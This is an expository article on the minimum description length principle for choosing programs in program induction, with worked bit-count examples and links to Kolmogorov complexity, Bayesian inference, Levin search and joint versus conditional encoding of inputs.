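# Minimum description length for program induction: choosing programs by how briefly they encode inputs and outputs

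## What does it mean to choose a program by description length?

Program induction means recovering a computer program from a few examples of its inputs and outputs. A person who knows what a program should do but cannot write it supplies the examples, and a computer searches for programs that reproduce them. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing among these programs. It selects the one with the smallest total of the bits needed to write down the program and the bits needed to write down the examples with the program's help. The principle comes from statistics and information theory, where people use it to choose among many kinds of models, and it applies here because a program is a kind of model.

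*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes a typical user as someone who knows how a spreadsheet column of names should look but cannot write the pattern-matching expression to reformat it. Its main example of widely used program induction is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. The user types a few entries in the desired form, and FlashFill infers a rule and fills in the rest of the column.

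Examples alone never determine which program the user has in mind. The pairs 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16 are a test case in *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026), a paper on program search in the small logic-programming language miniKanren. Squaring fits these pairs, but so does x² + c(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) for every whole number c, because the added product is zero at 2, 3 and 4. At 5, these programs give 25 + 6c, which takes values such as 25, 31 and 37. The same construction, with one factor for each known input, gives infinitely many programs that fit any finite set of examples but disagree on other inputs.

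Systems of this kind have tended to avoid the problem. Many return the first program they find that fits, and the user adds examples if the result is wrong. Designers also restrict the candidates beforehand with a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language built for one kind of task, that cannot express most of the silly programs. Chan and Cotterell point out that this reduces expressive power. Returning the first fit also builds in a hidden preference, since the result depends on the order of the search. If the search runs from short programs to long ones, it returns the shortest fit, and the hidden preference is very nearly MDL.

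For data without errors, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of choosing the predictor with the shortest description among those that agree with the observations, and breaking ties by a fixed convention. Applying this rule requires specifying what counts as a description and how to measure its length.

### Codes and code lengths

Data can be described briefly only if it has some regularity. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001, so a one-line loop can print it. The other records tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly have to contain the whole sequence.

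Measuring description length requires a code, which assigns each object that might be described its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. In Grünwald's example, the codewords are 0 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c. A receiver can read 01011 from left to right as a, b, c without separators between the codewords. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, 010 could mean either a followed by b or c followed by a. The original code avoids this ambiguity because no codeword is the beginning of another. A code with this property is called a prefix code, and MDL uses only prefix codes.

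Short codewords are in limited supply. Once a has the codeword 0, half of all possible strings (those that start with 0) are unavailable to everything else. The codeword 10 takes up a quarter and 11 takes the quarter that is left. In general a codeword of L bits takes up a share 2^(−L) of all strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than the whole:

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1$$

This is the Kraft inequality. It also holds in reverse: for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies it, somebody can build a prefix code with those lengths. Numbers that are positive and sum to at most 1 are just what one needs for probabilities, so every prefix code implies a probability for each object, and every probability distribution implies a code:

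$$L(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

L(x) is the description length of x. An object with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to describe, one with probability 1/256 takes 8 bits, and one with probability 1/1000 takes just under 10. Fractional lengths are harmless because rounding up to whole bits adds less than one bit to a message, and Grünwald insists that MDL uses only the lengths, never the actual strings.

The inequality also explains why a short description counts as evidence. At most 2^k objects can have a length of k bits or less, because each uses up at least 2^(−k) of a total of 1. In any programming language, therefore, no more than 1,024 programs have descriptions of 10 bits or fewer, and it is unlikely that one of so few would fit a long list of examples by accident. By the same counting, the chance that a given code shortens a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.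 This reasoning assumes that sender and receiver fix the code before they see the data, since anyone who chooses the code afterwards can assign the codeword 1 to exactly the data that turned up and encode them in a single bit.

Programs contain numbers, and numbers need a code of their own. If both sides know that a number lies between 0 and 255, and have no reason to favour any value, it costs log2 256 = 8 bits. With no upper limit things are harder, since the receiver has to learn where the number stops. The Elias gamma code, named after the information theorist Peter Elias, solves this by announcing the length first. To send a whole number k of 1 or more, write it in binary and put in front one zero for every digit after the first. Five is 101 in binary, so its codeword is 00101. The receiver counts two zeros and knows that three digits follow. The length is

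$$2\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. That comes to 1 bit for the number 1, 5 bits for 5, and 19 bits for 1,000. A code like this is universal in the sense that it copes with every whole number and stays within about twice the bits that an ideal code with a known limit would need. It also carries an opinion, namely that small numbers are likelier than large ones. The implied probability of k falls off roughly as 1/k².

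### A message in two parts

A two-part code is a message that states a model M first and then the data D with the model's help. Its length is

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents this choice as a protocol between two people. Bob has the inputs, and Alice wants to send him the outputs. She sends a model, then sends the outputs in the code that the model implies, and chooses the model that minimizes the total length of both messages. The length of the model acts as a penalty on complexity. Alice chooses a model that takes 10 extra bits to state only if it saves more than 10 bits on the outputs. When the model is a program that gets every output right, Bob can run it on the inputs, and Alice needs no more bits to send the outputs.

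Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis, but it doesn't specify how poorly a simple hypothesis may fit the data before we should reject it. According to Roos in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, MDL fills this gap by measuring both the complexity of the model and the misfit of the data in bits, so that we can trade one against the other.

Several people arrived at the idea while working on different problems. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print them. His work was one of three independent routes to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, addressed the more practical problem of sorting things,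 such as six species of fur seal, into classes based on measurements. They proposed that the best classification allows the briefest record of all the measurements. They included the description of the classes in the total length, since the receiver does not know it in advance. Wallace's line of work became minimum message length (MML), an explicitly Bayesian relative of MDL. Wallace and Georgeff (1983), in *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, later stated it in general form. In their formulation, an explanation consists of one binary string for the theory and another for the fit between theory and data, and the shorter explanation is better.

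The principle under its present name goes back to Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978). Rissanen was working on time series, and he started from the fact that the number of digits needed to write down a series depends on the model assumed to have generated it. Minimising that number determines both how many parameters the model should have and their values. According to Grünwald, Rissanen drew on Kolmogorov and the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, and knew of Wallace's work but developed his own mostly independently. Wallace had begun his work without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity.

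### The arithmetic of x + 3

A toy example, small enough to work by hand, shows how the rule behaves. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 255, at 8 bits each. The programming language has four symbols of 2 bits each: x (the input) is 00, "constant" is 01, plus is 10 and times is 11. The 8 bits after the "constant" symbol give the constant's value. Operators come before their operands, so x + 3 is written "+ x 3". The language therefore needs no brackets or end marks. Plus takes two operands, so the receiver knows that this program is over when both have arrived.

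The programs thus form a prefix code, and their Kraft sum, the sum of 2^(−length in bits) over all programs, is exactly 1. Call this sum S. The program "x" contributes 1/4, the 256 constants together contribute 1/4, and the programs that begin with one of the two operators contribute 2 × 1/4 × S². So S = 1/2 + S²/2, and the only solution is S = 1.

Every message starts with a flag bit, 0 for "table" and 1 for "rule". A table lists each input with its output. A rule gives a program and then only the inputs, and the receiver computes the outputs. Both sides know the number of pairs in advance.

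Suppose that the true program is x + 3 and that the sender, who does not know this, has seen one pair, (3, 6). The table is

0 00000011 00000110

which makes 1 + 8 + 8 = 17 bits. The program x + x also turns 3 into 6, and its message is

1 10 00 00 00000011

or 1 + 6 + 8 = 15 bits. For x + 3 the message is

1 10 00 01 00000011 00000011

where the first run of eight digits is the constant and the second is the input. That is 1 + 14 + 8 = 23 bits.

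The language has no subtraction, so its programs are all polynomials with non-negative whole coefficients (assuming that sums do not wrap round at 256). Only three such functions map 3 to 6: 2x, x + 3, and the constant 6. The constant takes 19 bits in all. The function 2x can be written in several ways, including "times x 2", which takes 23 bits, and "+ x x", which takes 15. The shortest message therefore encodes x + x, which is the wrong program.

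The doubling rule is wrong, and it fits the first pair only because 3 + 3 happens to equal 2 × 3. If the first pair had been (10, 13), no short rule would have fit, and the table, at 17 bits, would have beaten both the constant 13 (19 bits) and x + 3 (23 bits). The sender would then have had no general rule, which is arguably more honest after one example.

The second example is the pair (10, 13). Doubling 10 gives 20, and this code can't encode exceptions, so x + x is ruled out. The table grows by 16 bits to 33. The message for x + 3 grows by only the 8 bits needed to encode the new input, to 31. The correct program's message is now 2 bits shorter than the table, and after a third pair, (20, 23), it is 10 bits shorter.

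| Message | After (3, 6) | After (10, 13) | After (20, 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 17 | 33 | 49 |
| x + x | 15 | does not fit | does not fit |
| Constant 6 | 19 | does not fit | does not fit |
| x + 3 | 23 | 31 | 39 |

With n pairs, the table takes 1 + 16n bits and x + 3 takes 15 + 8n, so the rule's message is shorter by 8n − 14 bits. This margin is negative for one pair and grows by 8 bits with each further pair, because the receiver can compute the 8-bit output from the input. (The inputs take the same number of bits in both messages, so they don't affect the margin.) At a hundred pairs, the table takes 1,601 bits and the rule takes 815. The lookup table loses in the end, even though it never makes a mistake on the examples, because it exploits no regularity. Each new output takes the full 8 bits, while the 14-bit program is sent only once. The table is also useless for predicting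 new outputs, since it has no answer for an input outside the list.

The early lead of x + x does not depend on the language being so small. In *Where Induction Runs Out*, Ganeshan (2026) built a learner for integer sequences on the same principle. For each opening stretch of a sequence, it compares the bits needed to store the terms one by one with the bits needed for a recurrence, a rule that computes each term from earlier ones. It encodes numbers in the Elias gamma code, shifted by one so that zero has a codeword, with an extra sign bit where needed. The Fibonacci rule takes 22 bits: 4 for the shape of the recurrence, 12 for its three coefficients and 6 for the two starting terms. Storing the first 34 Fibonacci numbers one by one takes 759 bits.

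Ganeshan then fed the learner sequences designed to mislead it. One repeats the block 0101010. Its first seven terms alternate, and at the seventh the learner adopts a rule of period two. The eighth term refutes that rule. Storing the terms then gives the shortest description until the seventeenth term, when the learner finds the true rule, of period seven. Ganeshan calls the start of a sequence a deceptive prefix when it fits a wrong rule that is shorter than the true one. Deceptive prefixes also occur by chance, and among 440 random periodic sequences of 0s and 1s, 21.8 per cent made the learner change its rule at least once. Only two of 61 classical sequences from mathematics did, though Ganeshan had picked these well-known sequences by hand.

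### Overfitting as overspending on the model

A model overfits when it captures accidents of the examples and so fails on new inputs. Grünwald illustrates this with a set of noisy points. A straight line is too crude a fit. A polynomial of degree at most n − 1 can pass through all of any n points with different x-values, but it typically predicts new points very badly. A third-degree polynomial that misses most of the points slightly does better than either.

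A two-part message penalizes overfitting because each further coefficient adds bits to the model description, L(M). The coefficient shortens the whole message only if it removes more bits than that from the encoded errors, L(D|M). A polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors to encode, but it needs about as many coefficients as there are points, so the sender has moved the data into the model description without saving any bits. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode. The total is smallest for a polynomial whose degree lies between these two.

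Programs can also overfit in a cruder way. In any language with conditionals, one can write "if x is 3, return 6; if x is 10, return 13" and so on until every example has its own clause. This program passes every test, but it is just a lookup table with ifs added, and the ifs take extra bits. The plain table is always shorter, so the sender never has reason to choose the program. Ganeshan found the same with recurrences. The learner had a separate safeguard against overfitting, which admitted a recurrence only if the known terms supplied at least two more equations than it had unknown coefficients. Relaxing this requirement step by step, until there could be two fewer equations than coefficients, hardly changed the results. A recurrence with enough free coefficients to reproduce any terms took more bits than the terms themselves, so it was already ruled out by its code length.

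This protection works by limiting how complex a program can be for a given number of examples, and the limit applies to true programs as well as false ones. In the toy language, a program of p bits encodes n pairs more briefly than the table does only when 8n is greater than p. With three pairs, the program must be shorter than 24 bits. The program x(x + 3) + 7 takes 30 bits, so even if it generated the data, the sender's message is shorter if it copies out the pairs until the fourth one arrives.

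## How does description length relate to Kolmogorov complexity and Bayesian inference?

The bit counts for x + 3 came from a language made up for the occasion, and another language would have given other counts. Kolmogorov complexity removes most of this dependence by using programs for a universal computer, one that can imitate every other computer. Fix such a computer U. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

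$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the number of bits in p, and the programs of U form a prefix code. K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x as input.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, contrast K, which is a property of the message itself, with Shannon's information theory, where codeword length depends on the random source that produces the message. If a source can emit only two messages, one bit is enough to tell them apart, even when both are long novels.

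### The invariance theorem

K still depends on the choice of U, but only up to a constant. Take any other computer A, and let a be an interpreter for it, that is, a program that makes U behave like A. To run on U a program p written for A, put a in front of p. U has to know where a ends, and Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, marks the place by writing a 0 after every bit of a except the last, and a 1 after the last. This doubles the length of the interpreter, so for every x

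$$K_U(x) \le K_A(x) + 2\ell(a)$$

The extra term depends on A, not on x. Any two universal computers can simulate each other, so the complexities they give for an object differ by at most a constant, however long the object is.

The constant can be large enough that the choice of language decides the result for small sets of examples. With an interpreter of 5,000 bits, the constant is 10,000 bits, which hardly matters for a file of a billion bits but far exceeds the 8 bits that separated x + x from x + 3. Gács also points out that for any single string, one can choose a universal computer on which that string's complexity is zero.

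### Why no program can compute K

No routine can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose one did, and a loop used it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity is above one million bits. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. If the routine and the loop take 10,000 bits, and the number one million takes another 39 in the Elias gamma code, then a program of 10,039 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a longer routine, because raising the threshold adds only a few bits to the program.

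A computer can still approach K(x) from above. It runs more and more programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and records the length of the shortest one that has so far printed x and stopped. This length eventually falls to K(x), but nobody can be sure when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can tell whether it will ever stop.

Program induction usually avoids this problem by using a language that isn't universal. Every program in the toy language stops, so a computer can try all programs of up to 14 bits and determine which is the shortest that fits.

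### Ideal MDL and practical MDL

Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use K to state what they call ideal MDL. It selects the model M that minimises

$$K(M) + K(D \mid M)$$

When both parts of the two-part code are compressed as far as any program could compress them, their total length can never be lower than K(D), apart from a constant. Two useless models always reach that minimum. One is an empty model, which leaves the second part to encode all the data in K(D) bits. The other is a model that simply contains the data, which takes K(D) bits itself and leaves nothing for the second part to encode.

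Their example is a coin that lands heads n times in a row. Under the hypothesis that the coin is fair, each toss has probability 1/2, so the corresponding code needs n bits. But K(D | M) is the length of the shortest program of any kind, and "print n heads" takes only about log n + 2 log log n bits, or 17 bits plus a constant for a thousand tosses. This program describes the data without using the fair-coin hypothesis. Ideal MDL therefore cannot distinguish "the coin is fair" from "the coin is biased", while Bayes's rule selects the biased coin.

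Vitányi and Li deal with this by requiring the data to be typical of the model, meaning that no computable test would expose them as an unlikely product of it. The model must also be typical of the prior P. Under these two conditions they prove what they call the Fundamental Inequality:

$$K(M) + K(D \mid M) - \alpha \;\le\; -\log_2 P(M) - \log_2 P(D \mid M) \;\le\; K(M) + K(D \mid M)$$

The gap α is the complexity of the prior plus the complexity of the probabilities that M gives to the data. If both are simple, ideal MDL and Bayes's rule select nearly the same model. A program that gets every output right automatically meets the condition on the data, because it gives those outputs probability 1.

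Practical MDL keeps the sum but replaces each K with a computable length. The first part becomes the length of the program in a restricted language. The second becomes −log₂ P(D | M), the length of the data under the model's own code. This also fixes the problem in the coin example, because encoding a thousand heads under the fair-coin hypothesis now takes a full thousand bits. However, a restricted code misses any regularity that its language cannot express. A short program can print the digits of π, but the toy language would have to store a long list of them as a table.

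### Joint and conditional lengths

One can count the bits for inputs and outputs together or for the outputs alone. For Kolmogorov complexity a chain rule connects the two counts:

$$K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x)$$

One direction is easy. A program that prints x, followed by a program that turns x into y, prints the pair. The other direction is harder and holds only approximately. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) gives the error as logarithmic in the larger of K(x) and K(y), which means some small multiple of 20 bits when the complexities are around a million. The error arises because the shortest program for x also reveals its own length, K(x), which nobody can compute from x alone. With that number supplied, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a version that is exact up to a constant:

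$$K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x, K(x)) + O(1)$$

Let x be all the inputs and y all the outputs. Counting both adds K(x) to the total, whichever program is considered. At the level of K, including the inputs therefore makes almost no difference to how programs compare. However, the chain rule's error term can exceed the 8-bit margin that decided the toy example, and practical codes need not obey the chain rule at all.

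The rule is also symmetric, so K(x) + K(y | x) equals K(y) + K(x | y) up to the same error. Let x be a pair of 100-digit primes and y their product. A short program can compute y from x by multiplication, and another can recover x from y by trial division. The second would run for longer than the age of the universe, but running time doesn't affect K.

### The shortest message and the most probable program

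Bayes's rule gives the probability of a program M after somebody has seen the data D:

$$P(M \mid D) = \frac{P(M)\,P(D \mid M)}{P(D)}$$

P(M) is the prior, the probability of the program before any examples. Take the prior to be 2^(−L(M)), which the Kraft inequality allows, and take minus the logarithm of both sides:

$$-\log_2 P(M \mid D) = L(M) + L(D \mid M) + \log_2 P(D)$$

The last term is the same for every program, so the program with the shortest two-part message has the highest posterior probability, and a difference in bits corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. After the single pair (3, 6), the message for x + x was 8 bits shorter than the one for x + 3, so x + x was 2⁸ = 256 times as probable.

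Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, goes through this derivation for grammars and concludes that MDL adds nothing mathematically to Bayesian inference. In his view, it offers a convenient way to invent priors by designing codes. One of his small grammars takes 272 bits as plain text and 231 bits in a code that exploits the structure of grammar rules, so the structured code gives it a prior probability 2⁴¹ times as high. A Bayesian cannot avoid choosing among priors by treating all grammars as equally likely. There are infinitely many grammars but only finitely many below any given size, so under a uniform prior the probability of drawing one below that size would be zero.

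In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) accept the formal match but object to reading it as a claim about belief. A Bayesian who gives a program a high prior considers it likely, or at least expects to predict best by acting as if it were true. An MDL user may give the same program a short codeword only in the hope that it will predict reasonably well while data are scarce. Grünwald and Roos call the weights in such a code a luckiness function, because they determine for which data the user will be lucky and get good results early. These weights don't have to sum to 1. For two-part codes over programs, though, both readings lead to the same choice and differ only in what that choice means.

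### One program or all of them

Choosing the most probable program throws away the others, and Solomonoff's theory of induction keeps them. It gives an object x the total weight of all programs that print it:

$$Q(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

For prediction, the sum is over programs whose output begins with the data so far, and each possible continuation gets the share of the total weight that comes from programs producing it.

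The toy code is small enough to show the difference. After the pair (3, 6), ask for the output at input 10. Leaving out the 8 bits for the known input, the messages have these lengths and shares:

| Message | Bits | Share of the weight | Output for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + x and its equivalents | 7 | 76% | 20 |
| Table | 9 | 19% | any of 256 values |
| Constant 6 | 11 | 5% | 6 |
| x + 3 | 15 | under 1% | 13 |

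MDL predicts 20, which is wrong. The mixture also favors 20, but gives it a probability of only about three quarters. After the pair (10, 13), the description using x + 3 is 2 bits shorter than the one using the table, which makes x + 3 four times as probable. In the mixture, it is eight times as probable, because the mixture counts both "+ x 3" and "+ 3 x", which are separate programs of the same length.

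Vitányi and Li give an example in which using the single best hypothesis and averaging over hypotheses lead to different predictions. A coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and given the evidence, the first possibility has probability 2/3. Under the single best hypothesis, the chance of heads is 1/3. Weighting both hypotheses by their probabilities gives 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which is the better forecast.

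When the data are short, the best program may not predict what comes next. In Chen's example, the shortest program for 2, 3, 5, 7 is probably one that prints those four numbers literally. By the time the sequence has reached 89, a loop that prints primes is shorter than the list, and it predicts 97 next. A mixture of programs gives the loop some weight from the start, though Chen doubts that this weight would be enough to predict 11 with any confidence after four terms.

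By Levin's Coding Theorem, K(x) and −log₂ Q(x) differ by at most a constant number of bits for any finite object x, so the shortest program always contributes at least a fixed fraction of Q(x). For growing sequences, Gács proved that the gap is unbounded, but it grows extremely slowly. Vitányi and Li show that the gap stays bounded when the sequence is typical of the computable process that generates it, and that the most compressible continuation is then also the most probable one in the limit.

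If a computable process μ generates a binary sequence, the expected squared errors of Solomonoff's mixture's predictions sum to at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2 over the whole infinite sequence, or about 35 for a process with a 100-bit program. But the mixture's sum over programs is as uncomputable as K. Someone who needs only the next output does best to approximate the mixture, while someone who wants a program to keep and run has to pick one.

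### Minimum message length and one-part codes

Minimum message length (MML), Wallace's Bayesian relative of MDL, always uses a two-part message, so it too selects a single program. *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) notes that MML also differs from MDL in how it treats continuous parameters. MML rounds each parameter to a finite precision and counts the bits needed to state it. In the paper's worked example, a rule covers the prime numbers among the digits, and two probabilities describe how far to trust it. The background facts mention "prime" in 4 of 16 cases, so naming it takes 2 bits. Stating the two probabilities, 0.88 and 0.86, takes 6.5 of the message's 17.5 bits under a prior that expects accurate rules.

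MDL began in the same way, with rounded parameters in Rissanen's 1978 paper, but later moved away from it. Grünwald and Roos, whose survey updates Grünwald's 2007 textbook, regard the rounding as an unnecessary complication. A two-part code is also slightly wasteful, because it reserves a codeword for the same data under every model that could have produced them, and the sender uses only the shortest. A one-part code uses a whole family of models to encode the data directly, without specifying which member fits best.

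Its purest form is the normalised maximum likelihood code. This code takes the highest probability that any member of the family gives each possible data set, then divides these probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. For two tosses of a coin of unknown bias, two heads have a highest probability of 1, from a coin that always lands heads, and so do two tails, from a coin that always lands tails. A head and a tail have a highest probability of 1/4 in each order, from a fair coin. The sum is 2.5, so the code gives two heads and two tails a probability of 0.4 each, and each mixed order 0.1. Every outcome takes log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32, more bits than it would under the coin that fits it best in hindsight. This excess is called the regret, and no other code has a smaller worst-case regret. It grows slowly, as about half of log₂ n for n tosses.

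The sum runs over all data that might have occurred, which makes the code intractable for most practical models, such as deep neural networks, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). Prequential codes are the usual substitute. They predict each item from the earlier ones and add up −log₂ of the probability given to each item. For the coin, a standard rule predicts heads with probability (heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1). Two heads get probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, or 1.42 bits, which is close to the optimal code's 1.32. Without the added ½ and 1, the rule would predict tails with probability 0 after a single head, and a tail would then need an infinitely long codeword.

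Program induction has mostly stayed with two-part codes because the user wants the program, which a one-part code doesn't supply. Rounding is also less of a problem because programs are already discrete, and Grünwald and Roos consider ordinary code lengths a natural choice for discrete structures.

Normalising doesn't help here either. In a language that can express lookup tables, every possible set of outputs has a program that reproduces it with probability 1, so the best-case probabilities are all equal and the normalised code compresses nothing. Weighting each program by 2^(−L(M)) fixes this, but the result is the two-part code with every message shortened by the same number of bits, so the choice of program doesn't change. One-part codes are more useful inside the second part of a two-part code, for instance when outputs contain errors at an unknown rate.

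### Counting running time

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that is computable even for a universal language, because it limits how long each program may run. In phase k of the search, the computer runs every program of length ℓ up to k bits for at most 2^(k−ℓ) steps and checks whether the output fits the examples. Each extra bit of length halves a program's allowance. By the Kraft inequality, the whole phase takes at most 2^k steps, so it always ends. If a program of length ℓ needs t steps, including the check, the search finds it (or another that fits) after a total of at most about 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps.

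The search in effect minimises

$$\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)$$

to within rounding, so that doubling the running time counts for as much as one more bit of program. This changes the verdict on the two primes. Given their product, trial division needs up to about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to find a factor, which adds some 332 bits. Writing out the factor in full also takes about 332 bits, so the short but hopelessly slow program no longer has an advantage over simply storing the answer.

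Levin search is the fastest possible method up to a constant factor, but that constant is 2^ℓ for a program of ℓ bits, and in practice it dominates the search time. For the 30-bit program x(x + 3) + 7 in the toy language, the bound is about 4.3 billion times the program's running time, and each additional 2-bit symbol multiplies the bound by four.

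## What changes when the inputs are encoded as well as the outputs?

Every message about x + 3 contained the inputs, whereas Alice sent Bob only a model and the outputs. Her way of counting is called conditional encoding. For a program f and examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), it gives the length

$$L(f) + \sum_i L(y_i \mid x_i, f)$$

*Minimum Description Length Principle for Maximum Entropy Model Selection* (2012) encodes the class labels of the data but not the data themselves. It uses the total code length to determine how much information a classifier should extract from the data's features.

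Joint encoding counts the bits for inputs and outputs together:

$$L(M) + \sum_i L(x_i, y_i \mid M)$$

Here the model M contains a program and may also describe what the inputs look like.

### When the input bits cancel

Suppose that M contains only the program f, and that sender and receiver agreed on a code for inputs before they saw any examples. Each pair then takes L(xᵢ) bits for the input and L(yᵢ | xᵢ, f) bits for the output, so the joint length is

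$$L(f) + \sum_i L(y_i \mid x_i, f) + \sum_i L(x_i)$$

The last sum does not depend on f, so it adds the same number of bits to every program's total. The two criteria therefore rank programs in the same order and by the same margins, which is why encoding the inputs did not change the lead of x + 3 over the lookup table. The cancellation here is exact, unlike the similar result from the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, which had an error term.

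Even a model that describes the inputs may leave the choice of program unchanged. Let M consist of an input description m and a program f that makes no use of m. The joint length then splits into two brackets:

$$\Big[L(m) + \sum_i L(x_i \mid m)\Big] + \Big[L(f) + \sum_i L(y_i \mid x_i, f)\Big]$$

The sender can minimise each bracketed term separately, and the second is the conditional length. Joint encoding therefore changes which program is best only if the program refers to something in the input description. It can also change which program a search finds and which inputs the finished model accepts.

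### What a description of the inputs adds

Suppose a spreadsheet column holds dates such as 20261205 and the user wants 05/12/2026. With 128 possible characters, a plain code uses 7 bits per character, or 56 bits for each input and 70 for each output. If the code instead treats each input as four digits, then two digits, then two more, each digit needs only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so each input drops to 26.6 bits.

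The description also divides the input into three parts that the output rule can use. The rule becomes "third part, slash, second part, slash, first part" and needs no instructions for finding the right characters. In the grid-puzzle system of *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025), the output model can likewise refer to any part that the input model introduces.

A further gain is that the search can score a model before it is finished. Ferré points out that this is hard when a program is a chain of transformations, because a useful intermediate result may look nothing like the output. A description with blanks avoids the problem, since the sender can spell out whatever the model leaves open. For the dates, the bits per example fall as follows, leaving out the bits for the model itself:

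| What the model states | Joint | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 126 | 70 |
| The input has three parts, all digits | 96.6 | 70 |
| The output also ends with the first part | 68.6 | 42 |
| The whole output comes from the parts | 26.6 | 0 |

The criteria differ in the second row. Splitting the input saves 29.4 bits per example under joint encoding. Under conditional encoding it saves nothing and makes the model larger, so a search that accepts only steps that shorten the message would never split the input, and so would not reach the third row, where the split becomes useful. This is a reason to count the input bits even if the user cares only about the outputs.

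Joint encoding also penalizes a model for allowing too many inputs. "Any eight characters" describes every date correctly, but it takes 56 bits per input instead of 26.6, because it spreads its probability over strings that never occur. Without this penalty, "anything" would be as good a description as any other. The penalty also makes it possible to learn from positive examples alone. A system that has learned what a date looks like can flag an entry such as "unknown!" instead of shuffling its characters. It can also generate new examples. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (Ferré, 2023) notes that an ordinary transformation program offers no good way to do this, since a randomly generated input would usually break the regularities of the task.

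### When the description is too narrow

The toy language shows what can go wrong. Suppose every rule message includes 3 more bits to encode a number k from 1 to 8, where all inputs are below 2^k. Each input then takes k bits instead of 8. For the pairs (3, 6), (10, 13) and (20, 23), the smallest k that works is 5, which sets the limit at 32. The flag bit, the program x + 3 and the limit take 1 + 14 + 3 = 18 bits.

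| Limit on inputs | Flag, program and limit | Three inputs | Joint total | Conditional total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 32 (k = 5) | 18 | 15 | 33 | 18 |
| Below 256 (k = 8) | 18 | 24 | 42 | 18 |

The joint criterion selects the limit of 32 by 9 bits. If the user then enters 40, the model has no codeword for it and returns nothing, although its program would have given the right answer, 43. The conditional criterion assigns 18 bits to both models, so it does not favor the narrower one.

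Whether the limit is a mistake depends on where the examples came from. If inputs were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, three in a row would fall below 32 only once in 512 times, which corresponds to the 9-bit margin. A limit is therefore a reasonable guess when the examples are drawn at random from the inputs the program will later receive. But someone demonstrating a program to a computer may well choose small, convenient numbers, in which case the limit reflects the user's habits and is weak evidence about the task.

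Part of the problem is that the limit is absolute, so larger inputs have no codeword. The Elias gamma code, shifted by one to make room for zero, takes 5, 7 and 9 bits for the inputs 3, 10 and 20, a total of 21. It also takes advantage of the inputs being small, but it can still encode 40, in 11 bits. However, if the two codes have equally long descriptions in the language, the joint criterion still selects the absolute limit, which needs only 15 bits for the three inputs. A designer who wants to avoid such limits has to exclude them from the language or give them longer descriptions.

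Large inputs cause a different problem, because a joint total can improve a great deal while the predictions get worse. Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997), in *Bayesian Network Classifiers*, found this with Bayesian networks, which show the direct dependencies among variables and give each variable a table of probabilities. They used a joint MDL score to choose networks for 25 data sets, each with a class to predict from several attributes, and compared them with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the attributes as independent once the class is known. The networks did significantly better on six data sets and significantly worse on six. All the data sets on which they did poorly had more than 15 attributes. In two of these, with 35 and 36 attributes, the networks used only five attributes to predict the class.

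Friedman and colleagues trace the failures to the same split into input bits and output bits. A class with two equally likely values takes at most 1 bit per example, whereas 36 yes-or-no attributes can take 36. A network that saves 2 bits per example on the attributes therefore scores better than one that only predicts the class perfectly, even if it predicts the class no better than chance. The input bits and output bits can no longer be minimized separately, because the same network has to encode the attributes and predict the class.

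Scoring the class alone would fix this, but it makes the computation harder. The joint score splits into one term for each variable, so the best probabilities are the frequencies in the data, but the conditional score does not split this way. In *Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers by Maximizing Conditional Likelihood*, Grossman and Domingos (2004) compromised by choosing the network's structure with the conditional score and setting its probabilities with the joint score. Ferré met the same imbalance in puzzles with large input grids and small output grids, where the search worked only on compressing the inputs. He measures the inputs and the outputs each as a fraction of their original length, so that both count equally.

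### Learning with one length and relaxing with the other

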